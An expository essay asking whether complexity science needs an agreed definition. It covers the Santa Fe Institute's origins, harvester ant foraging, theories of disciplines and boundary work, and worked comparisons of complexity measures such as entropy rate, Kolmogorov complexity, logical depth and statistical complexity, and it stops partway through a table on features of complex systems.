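# Complexity science without an agreed definition of complexity: does a field need a settled core?

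## What is complexity science, and what counts as a discipline?

Complexity science is the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, brains, cities and financial markets. Its researchers come from physics, computer science, biology, economics and several other disciplines, and they work mostly with mathematics and computer simulation. Scientists studied such systems before the 1980s, but the field took its name and much of its shape in that decade from the Santa Fe Institute, a small private research centre in New Mexico. A complex system is roughly one whose parts interact to produce order that no part controls. Complexity scientists have never agreed on a more exact definition of either "complex system" or "complexity".

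A harvester ant colony is a good example. The ants forage in the desert for seeds that wind and floods scatter. They lose water while they search and regain it only from the fat in the seeds, so the colony benefits from having many ants outside when seeds are plentiful and few when seeds are scarce. The colony adjusts the number accordingly, yet no ant directs this. The queen has no authority and only lays eggs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two lessons from ant colony organization* (2016). The biologist Deborah Gordon writes in *Interaction Networks and the Regulation of Ant Colony Behavior* that no ant gives instructions to another.

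How the colony manages this is the subject of a paper by Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*. A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed and then carries it straight home, so plentiful food means quick returns. In a narrow tunnel at the nest entrance, ants that are ready to go out touch antennae with ants coming in, and the more often this happens, the sooner they leave. In 62 field trials the team kept returning foragers out of the nest for three minutes, and the rate at which other ants left went down. They then wrote the rule as an equation. If Aₙ ants return with food in time slot n, and Dₙ ants leave, the average rate of departure αₙ is

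αₙ = max(αₙ₋₁ − qDₙ₋₁ + cAₙ − d, m)

Each returning ant raises the rate by c, and each departing ant lowers it by q because fewer ants are then waiting at the entrance. The rate also decays by d in every time slot, but never drops below a small floor, m. The number of departures is a random draw around αₙ. When the team ran this rule on the recorded returns, the simulated departures followed the returns even more closely than the real ants' departures had. The team picked the best value of c separately for each trial, so the result is stronger evidence that a rule this simple can regulate a colony than that ants follow this particular rule. The equation has no term for the colony's supply of food or water, yet the colony's foraging tracks the food supply.

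Complexity scientists suspect that many different systems work in similar ways, and they hope to find common principles that explain the similarities. In *How can the study of complexity transform our understanding of the world?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2014) lists cells, brains, immune systems, social groups and markets, and finds the similarities among them "suggestive". People who study one such system closely can be more cautious. Prabhakar and colleagues write that it is not yet clear how the analogies among complex systems reveal general processes, and they set out to explain harvester ants first.

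### The aim of the Santa Fe Institute

The founders of the Santa Fe Institute were ambitious. In 1982 George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, began weekly discussions with senior colleagues about creating a new kind of institute. John German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own account of its origins, reports that they came to favour a graduate school that would award PhDs and have no departments. The physicist Philip Anderson, who took part, explained why in *Complexity II* (1992). Molecular biology, radio astronomy and other new fields had grown up outside or between the established university departments, so the group wanted an institution for work that the departments didn't cover. They incorporated it in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute and held two founding workshops that autumn. *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science*,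 by the physicist David Pines, dates the workshops to October 5–6 and November 10–11.

The sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni worked through the Santa Fe Institute's archives and interviewed 170 people in and around the field. He reports in *Complexity sciences* that the founders at first agreed only on using computers for interdisciplinary research. Some wanted to study artificial intelligence, a few cognition, others living things. An invitation letter of July 1984, which Stephen Wolfram quotes in *My Part in an Origin Story*, mentions only "emerging new syntheses in science". The founders settled on complex systems as their common subject only after several discussions, and the institute made organising "a general science of complexity" its core mission. It gave up the search for a general theory in the mid-1990s. Its present mission statement, as given in Brain Inspired's *How To Think Like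 a Complexity Scientist*, is "Searching for Order in the Complexity of Evolving Worlds", which is much less specific about founding a science.

### The objection, and three kinds of core

So the founders set up an institute before they had a subject, and settled on a subject before they had defined it. Critics inside the field included the mathematician John Casti, who complained in *The Simply Complex* that people were describing a "science" of complexity without anything resembling a definition. He joked that vagueness is useful for writing grant proposals, but said that making a science of something involves making the fuzzy precise. A stronger version of his objection is that a field whose members cannot say what they study is not a discipline.

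Few people dispute that complexity has no agreed definition. Mitchell (2008), in *Five Questions*, says there is no single good one, and that none of the roughly 40 on a well-known list by the physicist Seth Lloyd satisfies her. But she expects better terms to replace the loose ones as understanding of complex systems improves, so a definition would be a result of the research. Casti, by contrast, sees the lack of a definition as a serious obstacle now.

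The objection also relies on "what they study" being one thing, but the members of a field could share at least three. They might share a concept, so that everyone means the same by "complexity" and could in principle say which of two ant colonies is more complex. They might share a theory or a method, so that the same laws, or at least the same tools, apply to both ants and markets. Or they might share a subject matter, a set of things they all recognise as theirs to study, whether or not anyone can define it. A field has a settled core if nearly all its members accept one of these as defining the field.

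A field can share a method without having a clearly bounded subject matter. In *Computing complex systems*, Li Vigni (2025) observes that complexity scientists contribute to different disciplines but use almost only mathematical and computational tools, which looks like a shared method. He also found that they left the definition of their common object open from the outset so that virtually any discipline could join, which suggests that their subject matter has no clear boundaries. Even a shared subject matter is not enough by itself to give a field much of a core, since many disciplines can study the same subject. In a review of the literature on disciplines, Björn Hammarfelt cites the Dewey Decimal Classification used by libraries, under which a book on water may belong with metaphysics, religion, economics, physics, chemistry or geology.

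### What makes a discipline

Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, lists the characteristics of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories and concepts, a terminology, methods, and an institutional form such as university departments and professional associations. The more of these a field has, the more likely it is to count as a discipline. One could answer the objection by checking complexity science against this list, but most of the list doesn't help with the present question. If having a particular object of research is part of what "discipline" means, a field without an agreed object automatically scores lower, whether or not the lack of agreement does any harm. Krishnan thinks institutional form may be the most crucial characteristic, and notes that English literature is accepted as a discipline although it has no unifying theory or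 method and no stable object of research.

Sociologists of science mostly define disciplines by their institutions. In *Complexity sciences*, Li Vigni follows Yves Gingras and others in treating a discipline as a device for professional autonomy, a way for a group of researchers to control who does their kind of work. Richard Whitley, whom Hammarfelt quotes, called disciplines "units of labour market control". A definition by Turner in the same review spells out the mechanism. People with a degree in a subject hold the posts that award degrees in that subject, and students move between the departments where this goes on. From this literature one can take four signs that an observer can check without first settling what the field is about:

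- **Degrees and textbooks.** Universities teach the subject under its own name, up to the PhD, from a fairly standard body of material.
- **Journals and societies.** Members control the places where they publish and meet, and so decide what counts as good work.
- **Posts and careers.** Employers advertise jobs for people with this training, and a young researcher can spend a whole career in the field.
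- **Outside recognition.** The state, industry or the public treats the field's members as the people to turn to for certain tasks, and pays them for it.

None of these signs of a discipline has a sharp threshold. Jacobs, another author cited in Hammarfelt's review, requires degree-granting departments at a large number of universities, and by that test even astronomy is a doubtful case. The signs are more useful for comparing fields than for deciding whether a field is a discipline.

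A field has disciplinary status when it trains newcomers who find posts in it and train others in turn. This is separate from whether its ideas are good, and from intellectual acceptance, which a field has when people outside it use and cite its work. Li Vigni regards the cultural influence of complexity science as undeniable, since expressions like "tipping point" and "complex adaptive systems" have spread widely. But Li Vigni argues that the field is not a discipline, because its members' academic identity stays with their home subjects.

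His account of computational epidemiology illustrates the difference. In the 2000s, a small number of physicists who knew about networks began to model epidemics. Public health practitioners were reluctant to accept them as peers at first, but the models predicted well, the physicists got to know public health officers, and some of them won acceptance. They gained a place in public health without anyone having to create a chair of complexity science. Young researchers who spend time at a complexity institute, however, can have trouble finding a permanent job afterwards, because they have to persuade, say, a physics department that their work contains enough physics. A missing definition might hurt a field in one of these respects but not the other, so the objection needs testing against each.

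### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied decisions like whether a piece of work has "enough physics" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Philosophers had long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a scientific theory must be one that evidence could refute. Gieryn pointed out that people were already separating science from non-science every day. School administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and left out alchemy, and journal editors rejected manuscripts as unscientific. He used the term "boundary work" for the arguments in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart from a rival.

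The characteristics that scientists claim for science change with the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, and abstract and pure when contrasting it with engineering. Science really is all of these things, so Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. He expects boundary work when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and resources from rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudoscientists, or protect its autonomy from outsiders such as governments. He adds that the same style of argument is no doubt useful between disciplines and specialties within science.

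His case from early 19th-century Edinburgh is the most relevant here. George Combe promoted phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's mental faculties, as a science. His opponent William Hamilton objected that phrenologists compared quantities with no fixed standard or scale, and dismissed their principle as "a law which defines no phenomena". This is recognisably a complaint about a missing definition. Phrenology was also denied most of the signs of a discipline. Combe did not get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts, and Combe could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Some phrenological ideas did enter physiological psychology, though without Combe.

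An argument can be boundary work, and so partly about power, and still be correct. Phrenology was wrong about skulls, and Hamilton's complaint about measurement was fair. But after reading Gieryn's study, a reader who sees complexity science rejected for lacking a definition can also check whether the critic holds other fields to the same standard, and what jobs or money depend on the outcome.

### Is complexity a science? Three views

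Complexity scientists also disagree about whether their field is a science. Gershenson (2011), in *Complexity*, described three camps. Some people regard complexity as a young science, a few decades old, that has yet to reveal its full potential. Others think it will never be a science, because complexity is everywhere and a science of everything would be too broad to be useful. Still others say it is already a science. Gershenson thinks each view is correct to a degree, and that the choice depends on what one means by a science.

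David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, supports the claim that complexity is already a science. In an interview on Preposterous Universe, he holds that complex systems have enough in common to be a field of study. This claim concerns subject matter and could be true of a field with no degrees or posts. The argument that the field is still young is harder to assess, since nobody says when it should mature. Mitchell took a similar line in 2014, when she called complexity "the hope of a science" and, for the time being, a community of scientists from different disciplines. Six years earlier she had warned that it might go the way of cybernetics, a movement of the 1940s and 1950s that covered many of the same questions and came to be seen as premature. More than four decades after the founding workshops, the field's youth explains less than it did. Gershenson himself doubts that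 the label matters. He writes that there may never be a science of complexity itself, but that its ideas are spreading through all the sciences. In effect, he predicts acceptance without disciplinary status.

The view that complexity can never be a science depends on a particular definition of complexity. Gershenson's example is the amount of information needed to describe a phenomenon at a given scale. Describing a gas atom by atom takes far more information than giving its temperature and pressure, but describing anything at any scale takes some, so everything has some complexity. That alone doesn't rule out a science of complexity, since every object also has a temperature and thermodynamics is a science. But physicists agree on how to measure temperature, while there is no agreed way to measure complexity.

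## What is on Seth Lloyd's list of complexity measures, and do the measures agree?

Scientists have proposed dozens of ways to measure complexity, and Seth Lloyd's list of them is the best known. He recounts its origins in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 249*. In 1986 or 1987, when Lloyd was at Rockefeller University, his PhD supervisor Heinz Pagels suggested that they invent a mathematical measure of complexity. Pagels imagined a device like the hand-held scanners in *Star Trek* that would give a number when pointed at an object. Lloyd wondered whether complexity was simply a name for things that are hard to measure. He spent a month in the basement of the MIT library looking up what others had tried, and found that nearly every field had its own measures, which worked well within that field. Computer scientists, for example, count the logical operations a program has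 to perform, but it is unclear how to apply that count to a bacterium's metabolism.

Lloyd joined the Santa Fe Institute in 1988 and gave a talk there on 31 measures of complexity. He chose the number as a joke about Baskin-Robbins, the ice cream company with 31 flavours, and thinks there were considerably more measures. Later writers give different totals. Horgan (1995), in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, reported "at least 31" definitions. Peter Corning's *Complexity is Just a Word!* (1998) has "some three dozen", and Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, put the total at over forty. The list seems to have grown before Lloyd published it in 2001 as *Measures of Complexity*, an article in IEEE Control Systems Magazine. Wiesner and Ladyman counted this published version. The total also depends on what counts as a separate measure, because the published list has an entry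 for computational complexity in general and further entries for the time and the memory that a computation takes.

The 2001 article groups the measures by how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. Seven of the measures appear often in the literature. Three long strings, which Lloyd also uses in the interview, help distinguish several of these measures: a billion ones, a billion coin flips (with 0 for heads and 1 for tails), and the first billion binary digits of pi. Most people would call the string of ones simple, and few would call the coin flips complex. Pi is harder to judge because its digits look like coin flips but a short rule determines every one.

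### How hard is it to describe?

The oldest of the seven measures comes from Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs who studied how to send messages efficiently. If an event X has possible outcomes x with probabilities P(x), its Shannon entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. For a process that produces one symbol after another, the entropy rate is the entropy per symbol of very long stretches:

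h = lim H(X₁X₂…Xₙ) / n, as n grows without limit

This equals the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows all the earlier symbols. It is 0 for the sequence of ones and 1 bit for the coin. Researchers can estimate it from real data. Wiesner and Ladyman describe a team that recorded the electrical spikes of a motion-sensitive neuron in a fly and estimated how probable each pattern of spikes was. The team compared the entropy rate with and without an image in front of the fly, and interpreted the difference as the amount by which the image made the signal less disordered.

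The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes a general-purpose computer U print x and then stop:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

The choice of computer changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, by at most a constant, because any general-purpose computer can run another's programs after reading a fixed set of extra instructions. A string of a billion ones has a very low K because "print 1 a billion times" is a complete program. A string of coin flips almost always has a K close to the highest possible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. For nearly all the others, the shortest program is little more than "print the following" followed by the string.

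As measures of complexity, both correctly give the billion ones a low value but wrongly give the coin flips a high one. Horgan remarks that a text typed by monkeys is more complex than *Finnegans Wake* by Kolmogorov's standard. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, a computer scientist at IBM, concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is best thought of as a measure of randomness. He gives the example of a genome. The need to keep the organism alive fixes part of it, and the rest consists of "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could as easily have gone another way. The Kolmogorov complexity of the genome reflects the accidents more than the organisation.

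Entropy rate and Kolmogorov complexity give different results for pi. Feldman (2006), in *Some Thoughts on Complexity Measures*, points out that the entropy rate of pi's binary digits, estimated from how often each short pattern occurs, is 1 bit per digit, the same as for a fair coin. The Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because a short program can compute the digits. Whether pi looks random therefore depends on whether one models it with pattern frequencies or with programs.

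Kolmogorov complexity also has the drawback that no procedure can compute it for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string would require knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and no procedure can identify every program that does. As Marcolli notes in *Notions of Complexity and Information*, the length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound on K, but there is no comparable way to find a good lower bound. File compression can therefore show that a string is simpler than it looks, but it can't rule out an even shorter description.

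### How hard is it to create?

Bennett wanted a measure that would be high for a living organism and also for a dead body, a book or a fossil. Physical quantities like free energy, roughly the capacity to do work, were unsuitable because a vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human being. He also wanted complexity to obey what he calls a slow growth law, under which it can build up over a long history but cannot appear quickly. If one bacterium is put in a sterile bottle of nutrients, the bottle is soon full of bacteria, but by this standard the full bottle should be only slightly more complex than the single bacterium was.

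His answer was logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that prints a string. In the version that Wiesner and Ladyman give, T(p) is the running time of program p, and s is a small number of extra bits:

Dₛ(x) = min { T(p) : ℓ(p) − K(x) ≤ s and U(p) = x }

The allowance s keeps a string from counting as deep when a program just one bit longer than the shortest could print it at once. A billion ones are shallow because their short program only prints. The coin flips are also shallow because their shortest program already contains them. The digits of pi might be deep, since their short programs have to calculate them. Lloyd mentions the ancient Greek method of drawing polygons with more and more sides inside and outside a circle, which takes a very long time. But mathematicians now have much faster methods, and Bennett says only that the digits might be deep,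 because nobody had ruled out a small, fast program that produces them.

Logical depth is different from age. An old rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate everything that has happened to it since it solidified, even if its isotopes can be used to date it. Of the measures on the list, Bennett's best captures the idea that complex things have eventful histories. But its definition includes K(x), so logical depth is also uncomputable.

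Lloyd and Pagels (1988), in *Complexity as Thermodynamic Depth*, proposed a physical counterpart. They started from two intuitions: that a complex system is neither perfectly ordered nor perfectly random, and that a system plus an exact copy of it is hardly more complex than one system alone. A system now in state sₙ could have got there through many different sequences of earlier states. Its thermodynamic depth is the uncertainty about which sequence it was:

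D(sₙ) = −k Σ Pr(s₁…sₙ₋₁ | sₙ) ln Pr(s₁…sₙ₋₁ | sₙ)

The sum is over all possible histories, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result in physical units. Informally, Lloyd describes depth as the amount of physical resources, such as free energy, used to put a thing together. By that definition, a bacterium's metabolism is enormously deep, because it took billions of years of evolution to produce.

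The formula does not always match the informal version, because it depends on how the states are defined. Crutchfield and Shalizi (1998), in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, object that Lloyd and Pagels never said how to choose them, which makes depth "at root arbitrary". A fair coin illustrates the problem. If its states are heads and tails, then after n flips there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely histories behind the latest result, and the depth is (n − 1)k ln 2. It grows with every flip, although nothing complex is happening. But because no past flip affects the next, one can also treat the coin as always being in the same state. There is then only one possible history, and the depth is 0. Crutchfield and Shalizi recommend states of this second kind. Wiesner and Ladyman conclude that Lloyd and Pagels intended to measure history but produced a measure of disorder.

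### How organised is it?

Lloyd later worked with Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics and one of the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, on a measure that would ignore randomness. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. Formally, one replaces the string x with a set E of strings that have the same regularities, chosen so that x is a typical member, and takes the Kolmogorov complexity of the set:

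ε(x) = K(E)

For a sequence of coin flips, E is the set of all strings of the same length. A program can specify that set by giving the length, so the effective complexity is close to 0. Lloyd gives rough numbers for the air in a room, a case like Gershenson's gas. Describing the individual molecules would take something like 10³⁰ bits, and describing the regularities perhaps a hundred thousand.

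Effective complexity is difficult to apply because someone has to decide what counts as a regularity. Gell-Mann and Lloyd accept that this is up to the observer. Wiesner and Ladyman, following the philosopher James McAllister, add that nobody could carry out an instruction to find the set of which a rainforest is a typical member, because it leaves too much open. Effective complexity is also uncomputable, since it is the Kolmogorov complexity of those regularities.

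These are the results for the three strings:

| Measure | A billion ones | A billion coin flips | A billion digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate, estimated from frequencies | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Kolmogorov complexity | tiny | about a billion bits | tiny |
| Logical depth | low | low | possibly higher |
| Effective complexity | tiny | tiny | tiny |

Effective complexity and logical depth both give low values to the ones and the coin flips, as their inventors intended. They may disagree about pi, which has few regularities to describe but takes some work to compute. In an interview with Web of Stories, Gell-Mann admits that an observer sometimes can't tell which of the two kinds of complexity is present. Something that looks complicated may have many regularities, or it may be very simple but produced by an enormous computation.

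The last two measures apply to processes rather than to single strings. Excess entropy is the information, in bits, that the past of a process carries about its future:

E = H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together)

The three terms can each be infinite, so in practice one calculates the excess entropy E for longer and longer stretches of past and future and takes the limit. E is 0 for a series of coin tosses, because past tosses don't help predict future ones, and also for a constant stream of ones, because there is no uncertainty for the past to reduce. For a sequence that repeats every p symbols, E is log₂ p bits, because an observer can work out from the past where in the cycle the process is.

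Bennett considered and rejected a close relative of this measure, the information that distant parts of an object share. Smashing a piece of glass with a hammer takes only a moment, but the matching surfaces of the fragments share a great deal of information. The smashed glass therefore counts as highly organised by that measure, although it is shallow by Bennett's own measure.

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced statistical complexity in 1989. It is the amount of information about the past that one has to store in order to predict the future as well as possible. One first sorts all possible pasts into groups, so that two pasts belong together if they give the same probabilities for what comes next. These groups are the "causal states" of the process, although Wiesner and Ladyman warn that the name doesn't imply causation in any strict sense. If P(s) is the long-run probability of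 being in state s, the statistical complexity is

C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

Of the measures that try to capture organisation, this is among the more practical. Wiesner and Ladyman list calculations of it for protein configurations and atmospheric turbulence, so their claim that none of the classic measures can be implemented in practice or even in principle is too strong for this one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, Crutchfield's co-author on thermodynamic depth, and colleagues have also estimated it for rat neurons.

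### Four processes and three rankings

Entropy rate, excess entropy and statistical complexity are all measured in bits and easy to calculate for simple processes, so they are directly comparable. The table has four processes that each produce a sequence of zeros and ones.

| Process | Entropy rate | Excess entropy | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 010101… | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No double zeros: 0 is always followed by 1, and 1 by either symbol equally often | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0.918 |
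| Noisy: each symbol differs from the last with probability 0.4 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To derive the second row, let p be the long-run share of ones. A zero can only come after a one, and comes after half of them, so the share of zeros is p/2. The two shares add to 1, so p = 2/3. After a zero the next symbol is certain, and after a one it is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the entropy rate is (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1) = 0.667 bits.

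To predict this process, an observer needs to remember only whether the last symbol was a zero or a one. There are therefore two causal states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the statistical complexity is −(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) = 0.918 bits. For an observer who has seen no symbols, the next one is a zero with probability 1/3 and a one with probability 2/3, so the uncertainty is also 0.918 bits. Knowing the past reduces it to 0.667 bits, so the past provides 0.252 bits of information about the next symbol. Once that symbol is known, the past provides no further information about later ones, so the excess entropy is 0.252 bits.

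The fair coin has the highest entropy rate, followed by the noisy process, the process with no double zeros and the alternating process. Excess entropy reverses this order. The alternating and noisy processes tie for the highest statistical complexity, with the process with no double zeros just below them and the coin last. If the sequences were records of four ant colonies, with a one for every minute in which ants left the nest, three researchers each using a different one of these measures would disagree about which colony was the most complex.

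The alternating and noisy processes have the same statistical complexity in the last column of the table. Crutchfield wrote in 1994 that random processes have zero statistical complexity, simple periodic ones have a low value, and complex processes lie between these extremes. Wiesner and Ladyman reply that the measure increases with order. For a given number of causal states, it is highest when all of them are equally likely, as in a perfectly periodic sequence. Random disturbances usually make some states likelier than others, which lowers the value. The alternating process fits their argument, since its value of 1 bit is the maximum for two states. But the noisy process also has 1 bit, although it is almost as unpredictable as a coin, because zeros and ones remain equally common. So statistical complexity measures how much an observer has to remember, even if remembering it barely helps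 prediction, and isn't simply a measure of order.

Statistical complexity can also change abruptly. If the probability of switching in the noisy process is 0.49, its statistical complexity is still 1 bit, although its excess entropy is only about 0.0003 bits. At exactly 0.5 the process becomes a fair coin and its statistical complexity falls to 0. It takes around 10,000 symbols to tell the 0.49 process from a fair coin with any confidence, so an estimate from real data can depend on the length of the recording.

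Many complexity scientists would find none of these rankings satisfactory, because they expect complexity to be highest somewhere between order and disorder. Some have built that expectation into a formula by multiplying a measure of order by a measure of disorder. With entropy rate h as disorder and 1 − h as order, the four processes get 0, 0.222, 0.028 and 0, and the process with no double zeros now comes first. Feldman, who published a critique of one such measure with Crutchfield in 1998, dislikes the whole approach because these formulas have no clear interpretation and don't account directly for structure. They also give 0 to every process with no entropy, so a sequence that repeats every two symbols gets the same value as one that repeats every million.

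Feldman tested the expectation that complexity peaks between order and randomness by plotting excess entropy against entropy rate for several families of mathematical models. One was the logistic map, a simple equation whose output can be periodic or chaotic depending on one parameter. Its excess entropy was highest where its entropy rate was zero. Other models gave different patterns, and he concluded that no universal curve relates complexity to entropy. A peak in the middle is therefore an added requirement, which at least one well-motivated measure doesn't meet.

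### Electricity and magnetism before Maxwell

In the 2001 article, Lloyd argued that the measures are variations on a few themes, because researchers in different fields were asking the same questions about different objects. He did not see the length of his list as a sign of confusion. He compared the situation to the study of electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell, when physicists had met electric and magnetic forces in different experiments and treated them as separate. It later became clear that both were aspects of a single electromagnetic field.

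Mathematicians have proved several links between measures with very different definitions, which is good evidence for the first half of this argument. For a long random string, the average Kolmogorov complexity per symbol approaches the entropy rate. The rate at which thermodynamic depth increases as one looks further back is the entropy rate of the process run backwards in time. Statistical complexity is never smaller than excess entropy, since one can't predict more about the future than one has stored about the past.

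Some of the links connect measures from different groups on Lloyd's list. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, Koppel studied "sophistication", a measure of organisation. It is roughly the size of the part of a string's shortest description that captures the string's regularities. He showed that for infinite strings it is equivalent to Bennett's depth, up to a constant and with a suitable translation between the two. In 2010 Nihat Ay, Markus Müller and Arleta Szkoła proved that a finite string whose effective complexity is above a certain threshold must have enormous logical depth. The converse does not hold, since a string can be deep without having many regularities to describe.

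Other claimed similarities between the measures are more doubtful. Lloyd says in the interview that logical depth and thermodynamic depth are essentially the same where they overlap. Jon Machta disagrees in *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011). He studies parallel depth, the number of steps a computer would need if it could do many operations at once. He finds that it is closely related to logical depth but not to thermodynamic depth, which is based on entropy rather than computation. The coin example supports him, because a long record of flips is logically shallow, but its thermodynamic depth grows with every flip if the states are heads and tails.

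Other measures cannot be converted into one another by any formula. All periodic sequences have an entropy rate of 0, but their excess entropy can be arbitrarily high, depending on the length of the cycle. Shalizi makes this point more broadly in *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010), his slides for a summer school on complex systems. He distinguishes how hard it is to describe a system with the best model, how much data is needed to learn that model, and how much computation is needed to run it. He regards the three as "pretty much" independent.

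The measures reduce to fewer ideas than there are names, but nobody has reduced them to one. Maxwell's equations, by contrast, state exactly how changing electric fields produce magnetic ones and the reverse, and he used them to argue that light is an electromagnetic wave. Nothing similar has happened with complexity in the 25 years since Lloyd made the comparison. Most of the proofs have instead shown that a new measure contains an old one. When Crutchfield and Shalizi connected thermodynamic depth to the entropy rate, they learned more about the limits of thermodynamic depth than about a new quantity called complexity.

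Lloyd's later writing is more modest than the analogy, and is hard to reconcile with the hope for a single underlying quantity. In *Complex systems*, Lloyd (2002) lists fields from dentistry to Japanese calligraphy in which the word "complexity" appears, and says that the same mathematical techniques can't apply rigorously to all of them. He and Gell-Mann also wrote that capturing everything people mean by complexity would take a great many different concepts, although they thought that effective complexity came closest to ordinary usage.

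### What a measure is for

Harsher critics doubt that most of these measures are worth unifying. Commenting on Lloyd and Pagels's proposal in *Nature* in 1988, the physicist Rolf Landauer called thermodynamic depth one of the few efforts in the area that was "not conspicuously vacuous" and said that it deserved serious consideration. Shalizi quotes him in *Complexity Measures*, a page of notes from 1999 last updated in July 2025. Landauer's assessment looks less apt now, because thermodynamic depth turned out to have a serious flaw, while researchers can use statistical complexity, which Crutchfield and Young published in 1989.

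Shalizi writes that new measures keep appearing and that most of them are impossible to compute for anything one would want to know about. He adds that their inventors almost never relate them to any other variable, so the measures are not part of a theory of when or how things become complex. This second complaint is more damaging, because better algorithms or more data could not fix the problem. Physicists value temperature because they can measure it and because it appears in laws about heat, pressure and chemical reactions. A complexity measure that appears in no law would be of limited use even if everyone agreed on it. Shalizi is not a neutral judge, as he has worked on statistical complexity for much of his career and recommends it. He jokes about this himself, calling the measure Crutchfield's "patent remedy".

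The computer scientist Dominique Chu (2008) draws a related distinction in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity* between the operational part of a scientific notion, which specifies how to measure it, and the conceptual part, which gives the measurement its meaning. For example, anyone who can measure heat Q and temperature T can also calculate Q² times the square root of T, but there is no reason to expect that number to reveal anything. Chu thinks that many complexity measures have trouble with the operational part, but that the conceptual part is the main obstacle. To check whether a measure captures complexity, researchers would already have to agree on what complexity is, and they don't. Chu's survey includes one measure that is highest for random strings and another, for populations of organisms, that is highest when all the genomes are identical.

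Shalizi lists questions that nobody can answer without an agreed measure of complexity: whether humans are more complex than whales or termite mounds, whether any organism is more complex than a hurricane, and whether living things have become more complex over time. Chu calls the absence of a practical and generally accepted definition the main obstacle to progress on the last of these. But he thinks biologists can get around it by studying how well-understood properties change over evolutionary time and leaving "complexity" as an informal word. If those studies go well, a consensus on its meaning may follow. Mitchell similarly expects better terms to come out of research. The missing definition therefore seems to block questions about complexity itself, but not work on complex systems.

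Feldman is more relaxed than Shalizi. He advises researchers to put an adjective in front of "complexity" and to state their modelling assumptions clearly. Since the value of a measure depends on the model, he expects any statement about complexity to be partly about the observer. This conflicts with Pagels's idea of a scanner that would give everyone the same reading, but it is less of a problem for a biologist comparing two neurons, who can use the same method for both.

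Wiesner and Ladyman argue that complexity is a collection of features, and that every measure captures one or two of these rather than complexity itself. Entropy rate and thermodynamic depth measure disorder. Effective complexity measures order, statistical complexity measures order and memory, and logical depth combines order with history. On this view, the rankings in the table can differ without contradicting each other, just as the tallest of four people can also be the lightest. Bennett had earlier taken a similar view, writing that there are many satisfactory definitions of different kinds of complexity.

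Wiesner and Ladyman seem right about the measures, and their view answers the charge that most of them are empty, since a researcher can have a good reason to measure disorder or memory. But it gives up the single answer that a shared concept was supposed to provide. Someone who asks which of two ant colonies is more complex will get several answers, and Wiesner and Ladyman have no formula for combining them. Their view also depends on first deciding which features make a system complex. They have listed such features, but the list can settle the disagreement about measures only if other researchers accept it.

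## Do researchers agree on what a complex system is?

Wiesner and Ladyman's list of features grew out of an earlier attempt to work out what scientists mean by a complex system. *What is a Complex System?* (Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner, 2013; preprint 2011) starts from nine quotations. Seven come from an April 1999 special issue of *Science* on complex systems, and the other two come from articles published in 2007 and 2009.

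The definitions in the special issue reflect the contributors' very different subjects. Two physicists wrote that complexity means "structure with variations". Two chemists mentioned sensitivity to small disturbances, a large number of interacting components, and many pathways along which a system can develop. A team that studied signalling inside cells described a complex system as one that is difficult to understand and verify. Researchers on animal groups wrote about self-organisation and collective decisions, while a specialist in landforms wrote about nonlinear processes and energy from outside. A climate scientist required only multiple interactions between many different components. The economist Brian Arthur emphasised that the elements of a system react to the pattern they create together.

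*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a long review by a physicist, discusses the same special issue and points out that these characteristics are not equivalent. Anyone who picks one as the definition still has to work out how the others relate to it. But five of the seven quotations mention a large number of parts, so they have more in common than their wording suggests.

### Which features are necessary, and which are sufficient?

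A feature is necessary if every complex system has it, and sufficient if everything that has it is a complex system. Ladyman and colleagues considered seven candidates. Their verdicts in the preprint were:

| Feature | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Counterexample to sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | No | No | A single chaotic pendulum |
| Feedback | Yes, in systems that change over time | No | The governor of a steam engine |
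| Spontaneous order | Yes | No clear verdict | |
| Robustness and lack of central control | Yes | No | A random system, which has no order to disturb |
| Emergence | Yes, in a weak sense | No | An ideal gas |
| Hierarchical organisation | Open question | No clear verdict | |
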